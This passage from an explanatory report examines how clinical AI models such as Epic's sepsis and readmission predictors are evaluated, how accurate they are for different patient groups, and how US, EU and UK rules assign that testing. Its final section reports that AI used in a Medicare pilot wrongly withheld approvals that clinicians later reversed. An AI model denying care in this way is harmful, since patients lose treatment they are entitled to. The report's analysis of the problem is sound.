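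The variation between sites still matters to a hospital about to install the model. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alert threshold would have to be a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. With thresholds set this way, 13% of flagged patients at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or receive many more false alarms than it expected.

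Even finding out what the developer claims can be difficult. Patel's team took Epic's figures from documents that only people at customer institutions can open. Wong's team learned the figures for the second sepsis model in an online meeting with Epic staff.

### Why the figures differ

Differences between the patients tested explain most of the readmission gap. The pooled figure includes a Swiss hospital, a group of cancer patients and a group receiving intravenous antibiotics at home, for whom the model scored 0.51, barely better than guessing. At three Duke University hospitals that tested it on ordinary inpatients, it scored between 0.72 and 0.76, about what Epic had reported.

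The end-of-life figure has a similar problem, because two of the three independent studies covered only cancer patients. The model scored 0.71 and 0.73 in those studies, and 0.82 in the third, which covered people aged 65 or over in general. Patients who are all seriously ill are harder to rank by risk, so part of the fall from 0.89 probably comes from the choice of patients.

Differences between hospitals may also explain much of the gap for the first sepsis model. None of the 11 results that Patel and colleagues pooled was higher than 0.72. But the old model scored from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems when Wong's team ran it silently beside the new one. The highest score is slightly above Epic's published range. Epic may therefore have reported its three test sites accurately, but they were a poor guide to the hundreds of hospitals that installed the model.

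No single laboratory test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so researchers have to infer it from the record. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient's organ function had worsened at around the same time. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, note that Epic built the first version of its model with a different definition, based on lactic acid levels. A model will look worse when researchers test it with a different definition of sepsis from the one used to train it.

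The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could raise its score after the doctor had noticed it. The model would then look more accurate in a test that counted those late predictions than in one that counted only earlier ones.

A sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and evaluators have to decide which scores to count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of evaluating the second Epic model on the same 31,951 hospital visits at three hospitals near Boston. The usual method gives each visit one score. The team used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole visit for everyone else. This method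 gave an AUROC of 0.86.

The team then assessed the model repeatedly during each visit, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts per correct alert rose from 6 to 24. When the researchers also simulated a hospital that silences further alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, close to chance.

Both methods are reasonable. The first measures whether the model flags the right patients at some point, and the second measures whether a nurse should take the latest score seriously. But a company and an outsider could use the same patients and report 0.86 and 0.62 without either making an error. The choice of method can also affect a comparison between patient groups, because people who stay longer have more chances to trigger a false alert.

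Developers can choose their test sites and which results to show customers, but independent studies are selective too. Patel and colleagues suspect that researchers publish fewer disappointing results, which would make their pooled figures too high. Journal editors may also be keen to publish the failure of a widely used product, which would have the opposite effect. The review by Patel and colleagues also left out studies that did not report an AUROC. Ostermayer's study did not report one, and it found that the first sepsis model gave useful warning of only 14.7% of sepsis cases in two Houston emergency departments.

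Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes. The results for the second sepsis model suggest that the definition mattered a good deal. Epic built that version with the same general definition that the outside researchers used, and its figures then agreed with theirs. Local adjustment is unlikely to be the main reason for the agreement. All four of Wong's health systems had tuned the model on their own patients, but Tuttle's hospitals had not, and they still obtained 0.86 with the usual method. Epic had also changed the type of model, so the agreement can't be attributed to the definition alone.

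### Accuracy for each group of patients

These overall figures don't show whether a model is biased, because a model can perform equally poorly for every group. Patel and colleagues give no results by race or sex. The patients in Ostermayer's study were 59% Hispanic and 26% Black, and Ostermayer and colleagues think that racial differences from the original test population probably contributed to the model's poor performance. They did not report its accuracy for each race, so their data can't confirm this.

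Tuttle and colleagues did break their results down by group. The table uses the threshold Epic suggests for a first evaluation, with one score per visit.

| Patients | Sepsis cases | Cases flagged | Visits without sepsis that the model left unflagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 99% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 91% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 68% | 0.75 |
| White | 775 | 63% | 85% | 0.84 |
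| Black | 77 | 60% | 94% | 0.89 |
| Asian | 93 | 59% | 88% | 0.85 |

The model's AUROC is highest for the youngest patients and lowest for the oldest. Yet it missed the largest share of sepsis cases among the youngest, almost two-thirds, and the smallest share among the oldest, a third. Chance can't plausibly explain this 32-percentage-point gap, even though the youngest group had only 54 cases.

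This gap may not be unfair. Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest patients, so a threshold that suits the average patient will flag fewer young ones. A hospital could use a lower threshold for younger patients and accept more false alarms, but staff who looked only at the AUROC would not know they had this choice.

Tuttle and colleagues describe performance as similar across racial groups. The model flagged 63% of White patients with sepsis and 60% of Black patients with sepsis. But there were only 77 Black cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a rate about 8 points higher for Black patients to one 15 points lower. The data are therefore compatible with no bias or with a gap as large as the one in the emergency department.

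Wong's team had many more patients and also audited its results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. It found that performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, with no major sign that race or sex had a separate effect. This is the most reassuring evidence on the second sepsis model. But the audit compared AUROCs and typical scores, not the share of cases missed at each hospital's alert threshold, and Tuttle's results for age show how much these two kinds of measure can differ.

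Wong and colleagues also analysed each health system separately. About 92% of the visits by Black patients were at Emory and MetroHealth, the two systems where the model did best. Pooling all the patients might have made the model look better for Black patients because of where they were treated.

The data could still hide a difference in accuracy between groups. The developer advises against relying on early scores for patients who have no blood count in the first hour, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If one group tends to wait longer for blood tests, more of its cases will be missing from the accuracy figures.

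The definition of sepsis is a more serious limitation. It requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated counts as not having had it. If clinicians miss sepsis more often in one group, the records could fail to show a gap between groups. Undiagnosed heart disease could have the same effect in the emergency department.

Alerts can also change the records used to judge them. If an alert prompts a doctor to take a culture and start antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert will look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new model was deployed. The hospitals in Tuttle's study ran the model silently, so its scores could not affect treatment. Patel and colleagues recommend a silent trial before a hospital turns on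 alerts from any of these models.

A silent trial does not solve the problem of untreated patients. A hospital could randomly sample, from each group, patients whose organ function worsened but who never received antibiotics, and have physicians review their files with race and the model's score removed. The reviewers might share some of the treating doctors' blind spots, but unlike the treating doctors at the time, they would know how each patient fared over the following days.

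## Surveys and rules on who evaluates clinical AI in practice

Hospitals hold the outcome records that these audits need, but not all have the staff to use them or are required to. The best evidence on how many use them comes from the American Hospital Association's annual information technology survey of US hospitals.

### How many hospitals test for bias

The figures people usually quote come from a January 2025 study in *Health Affairs* by Nong and colleagues. Healthcare Dive reports that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias.

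Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, give a fuller breakdown from the same survey. They work for the federal office that funds the survey. The association invites the chief executive of every US hospital to take part, and the chief information officer usually answers. The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. The table covers hospitals that used predictive AI.

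| What hospitals reported | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested some or few models for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested some or few models for bias | 29% | 17% |

The often-quoted 44% therefore seems to count only hospitals that had tested most or all of their models. Some of the same researchers used that definition in a later study, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. Almost three-quarters of hospitals had tested at least one model for bias in 2023, and that share barely changed in 2024. The improvement came from hospitals that tested more of their models.

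In 2024, 21% of respondents did not know whether anyone had tested their hospital's models for bias, although they were supposed to be the people who knew most about its technology. Apparently only about 5% of hospitals said they had tested none of their models.

The wording of the question makes the positive answers hard to interpret. The question was what share of models the hospital had evaluated for bias on its own data, with "false positive parity across patients from different races, conditions, or other factors" as an example. A false positive is a healthy patient whom the system flags as ill. In the emergency department example, 900 men and 900 women had no blocked artery. If the system had sent 90 of each for a scan, the false positive rate would have been 10% for both sexes. The hospital could truthfully have reported that it had tested for bias and found none, even though the system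 missed 35% of the ill women and 20% of the ill men.

Respondents also did not have to say how many patients they tested, which groups they compared, what they found or whether they changed anything. The Stanford audit took months, so it seems unlikely that more than half of these hospitals ran anything similar on most of their models. Some may have counted a supplier's presentation of local results as an evaluation. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences in response rate by hospital size, ownership and region, but this can't correct for hospitals that ignored the survey because nobody there oversees AI.

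*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports nearly identical figures, with bias testing rising from 45% to 56.9%. It uses the same survey, so the agreement confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether the hospitals answered accurately.

### Hospitals with fewer resources test less

The next table shows how the answers varied. The columns on testing count hospitals that had tested all or most of their models.

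| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI, 2024 | Tested for accuracy, 2024 | Tested for bias, 2023 | Tested for bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 41% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 45% | 60% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 35% | 43% |
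| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 85% | 83% |
| Records from the market-leading supplier | 90% | 80% | 45% | 64% |
| Records from another supplier | 50% | 52% | 42% | 45% |

Independent hospitals made almost no progress in a year when hospitals in larger systems improved by 16 percentage points. The comparison doesn't adjust for other differences, such as size, and independent hospitals are often small. The rate for for-profit hospitals should also be read with caution, because only 222 of them answered in 2024 and many belong to chains. If one head office sets the policy for dozens of hospitals, their answers provide little more information than one separate observation.

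Nong's team also found that hospitals with high operating margins and those that had developed models in-house tested more, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. A hospital that can build a model already has the data and analysts to test one. But when it tests a model it built, it is also the developer, so some of the "local evaluation" in these surveys is testing by the developer.

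The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the reasons that Nong's team, rather than the hospitals themselves, suggested for weak testing: cost, too few technical staff, no financial reward, underestimating the harm, and a belief that nobody requires testing.

In the 2024 survey, hospitals also reported who was accountable for evaluating models. Two-thirds named a committee or task force for predictive AI, 60% department leaders and 41% IT staff. All the answer options were within the hospital or its parent system, so the results can't show how many hospitals use an independent evaluator.

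Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a newer wave of the survey, which 2,203 hospitals answered between April and October 2025 (a response rate of 55%). They found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier, most commonly to listen to consultations and write the clinical notes. The testing figures for 2023 and 2024 cover only predictive models, and comparing false positives would not reveal whether note-writing software leaves out more of what some patients say.

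### What US rules require

The FDA reviews AI products that count as medical devices. The developer tests the product at its own expense and pays the agency a fee, and FDA staff examine the results. They can ask for more evidence, but they don't normally run the product on patient records of their own. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that developers report results for subgroups of patients but does not require it.

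Much decision-support software never reaches this review. Congress exempted some of it from the definition of a device in 2016. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Exempt software must support a health professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

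In January 2026 the FDA allowed more clinical software to be used without its review. The main change, described in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the agency will generally not require review of a tool that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's lawyers note that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The agency issued the guidance without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size.

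The exemption relies on clinicians as the safeguard, although clinicians in experiments often accepted biased advice. Clinicians also review one recommendation at a time under the exemption, which can't reveal a gap between groups.

Since January 2025, another federal rule has required disclosures that give hospitals some information about tools outside the FDA's review. If health-record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) included a predictive tool, the supplier had to show users 31 facts about the tool, including who paid for it, what data it learned from and how well it performed (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists "demographic validation benchmarks" among the disclosures. Suppliers also had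 to manage the tool's risks. Hospitals still received only the developer's account of the tool, but they could compare it with their own patients' results.

ONC is now withdrawing both duties. The final rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes ONC's original proposal, which would have removed 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but it still drops the AI disclosures.

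According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule. The government estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion, but that includes savings from the other criteria the rule removes. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also expects lower barriers to certification to increase competition and give hospitals more choice.

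ONC is probably right about clinicians, but a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital committees that buy and monitor AI. A committee can still demand the same facts in a purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. That will be easier for a large hospital system than for an independent hospital with few alternative suppliers.

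The 2024 survey can't show whether the disclosures helped hospitals test, because it ended in September 2024, before suppliers had to provide them.

Federal law also bars healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 rule explicitly extends this ban to decision tools. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* notes that the rule covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use one of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. They had to comply by May 2025.

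This duty does not require hospitals to test their tools. A hospital can look for race among a tool's inputs without measuring how well the tool serves each group. The cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so a search for tools that use race would have missed it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but somebody would have to find the disparity first.

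Enforcement is also uncertain. In 2025 the American College of Radiology cited changing priorities, the removal of online guidance and a reorganisation of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which is responsible for the rule. In June 2026 the department announced that a federal court had struck down part of the 2024 rule in a case about its gender-identity provisions (HHS, 2026). It said core protections remained in effect, so the duty on decision tools appears to survive.

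The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems, universities and technology companies. The guidance advises hospitals to ask suppliers how they tested for bias, check whether a tool suits their own patients, and keep monitoring it. It also encourages confidential reporting of safety problems. A hospital can ignore this advice without breaking an accreditation standard, and patients would not normally see the results of these checks.

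An Illinois law and the White House accord of September 2026 contain new outside-audit commitments for developers of the most capable AI. These are general safety measures and do not appear to require tests for bias between groups of patients.

### Europe and Britain

In the European Union, the developer also runs the tests, but a "notified body" checks the evidence for all except the lowest-risk devices. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that national governments authorise to assess products. The developer chooses and pays its notified body, an arrangement that Brundage and colleagues criticise in other industries. Governments supervise these bodies and can withdraw their authorisation, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

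The EU's AI Act would give notified bodies considerably more power over high-risk medical AI. They could get full access to training and test data where their assessment requires it. If the developer's tests did not satisfy them, they would have to run adequate tests themselves. The developer's instructions would also have to describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

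These duties were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027, but the EU has delayed them until August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed that the Act's high-risk requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices, which would then be regulated mainly under device law.

Even with full access, a notified body could still miss errors in the labels that trained the system.

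Britain has a similar system of "approved bodies", which developers also pay. Its medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), also runs a programme called the AI Airlock. A few developers at a time work with the regulator and other experts to figure out how to test products that don't fit existing rules well, such as software that writes radiology reports. The MHRA has published reports on what it learned. The programme can develop better tests, including tests for bias, but it covers too few products to serve as a general check. In September 2025 the MHRA also launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

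| Rule or programme | Who tests, and who pays | Data the tester can use | Results by patient group | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device review | Developer | Its own | Recommended, not binding | Summary, often without patients' race |
| US disclosure rule, until 28 December 2026 | Developer | Its own | Included in the disclosures | To users of the software |
| US anti-discrimination rule | Hospital, if it decides to test | Its own records | No set analysis | Not required |
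| Joint Commission guidance | Hospital | Its own records and the supplier's answers | Bias assessment advised | Not required |
| EU device rules | Developer, which also pays a notified body to check | Its own | No specific rule for AI | Summary for implants and the highest-risk class |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | As above, with tests by the notified body if needed | Notified body may see training and test data | Where appropriate | In the instructions for users |
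| British device rules | Developer, which also pays an approved body to check | Its own | No specific rule for AI | No general duty |
| AI Airlock | Developer with the regulator; public money supports the programme | Varies by project | Varies by project | Programme reports |

None of these rules guarantees that an independent evaluator will compare a system's advice with later outcomes for each patient group. The duties that American rules place on hospitals also don't cover chatbots that people consult at home.

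### Central laboratories, hospitals or developers

The Coalition for Health AI has promoted a network of "assurance laboratories" that would test products for many hospitals. A laboratory could hold patient data that developers have never seen, employ statisticians and health equity experts, and spare small hospitals from repeating the same work. It could also test a product before any hospital installs it.

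Critics, including Republican members of Congress, have objected that large technology companies and hospital systems could influence the laboratories that evaluate their smaller competitors. A laboratory that depends on developers' fees would have the same incentive to please them as a notified body does. Relying on a few laboratories also creates a statistical problem, because if they all use the same reference dataset, any error in its labels will skew every result in the same direction.

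A laboratory also can't predict how the product will work on a particular hospital's wards. Wong and colleagues, for example, found that Epic's second sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds at different hospitals. Supporters of local testing therefore want each hospital to check a tool on its own patients before using it, and to repeat the check as patients, staff and software change.

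Most hospitals could test overall accuracy this way, but a small one can't measure bias reliably by itself. Suppose it sees 100 patients a year with a serious condition, 10 of them from a minority group, and its AI system misses 15% of ill patients in that group and 10% of everyone else. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an audit would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90/9) / 0.05² ≈ 431

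ill patients from the minority group and nine times as many others. The hospital would take 43 years to see that many patients, but 43 such hospitals could supply the records in one year. The auditor would have to compare patients within each hospital before combining the results, so that differences between hospitals did not look like differences between groups.

Pooling would combine some advantages of central and local testing. Hospitals could run a common analysis and share only the counts, which would reduce the privacy problem, though very small counts can still identify patients. The hospitals would still depend on one another's record-keeping, and averaging could hide a fault at a single hospital.

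Testing by developers is cheaper for hospitals, and a developer can correct the fault for every customer at once. This supports ONC's view that removing duplicate requirements would leave more money for better products. But the developer of the cost algorithm had the data to find its bias and apparently did not look for it until outsiders did, so developers need a reason to look for bias as well as the ability to find it.

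### Who pays

Local testing takes staff time that hospitals rarely recover. If every audit took as long as the one at Stanford, about 115 hours per setting, auditing ten models would occupy one employee for more than half a year. The hospital would do all the work, but other hospitals with the same models would also benefit if it published the results. Each hospital therefore has a reason to wait for another to do the audits.

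Developers can more easily afford to pay, but an evaluator they choose and pay is not independent. A levy on sales of clinical AI would avoid this problem if a public body collected the money and assigned the evaluators. Hospitals would probably pay part of the levy through higher prices, and small developers would need a lower rate or an exemption. Hospitals could also hire an evaluator jointly, which would give independent hospitals more bargaining power over access to data.

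A Medicare pilot shows what public oversight can uncover when developers have a financial stake in the outcome. In six states, companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, should approve treatments in advance. Their pay depends partly on how much money refusals save. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the requests. The clinicians therefore reversed about 58% of the cases where the AI had withheld approval.

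In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare also sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. It did not announce this, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. The approval figures are not broken down by patient group, so they can't show whether the AI wrongly withheld approval from one group more often. The agency could check by comparing reversal rates by age, sex and race, and then having independent clinicians review a random sample of the requests that its own reviewers had refused.
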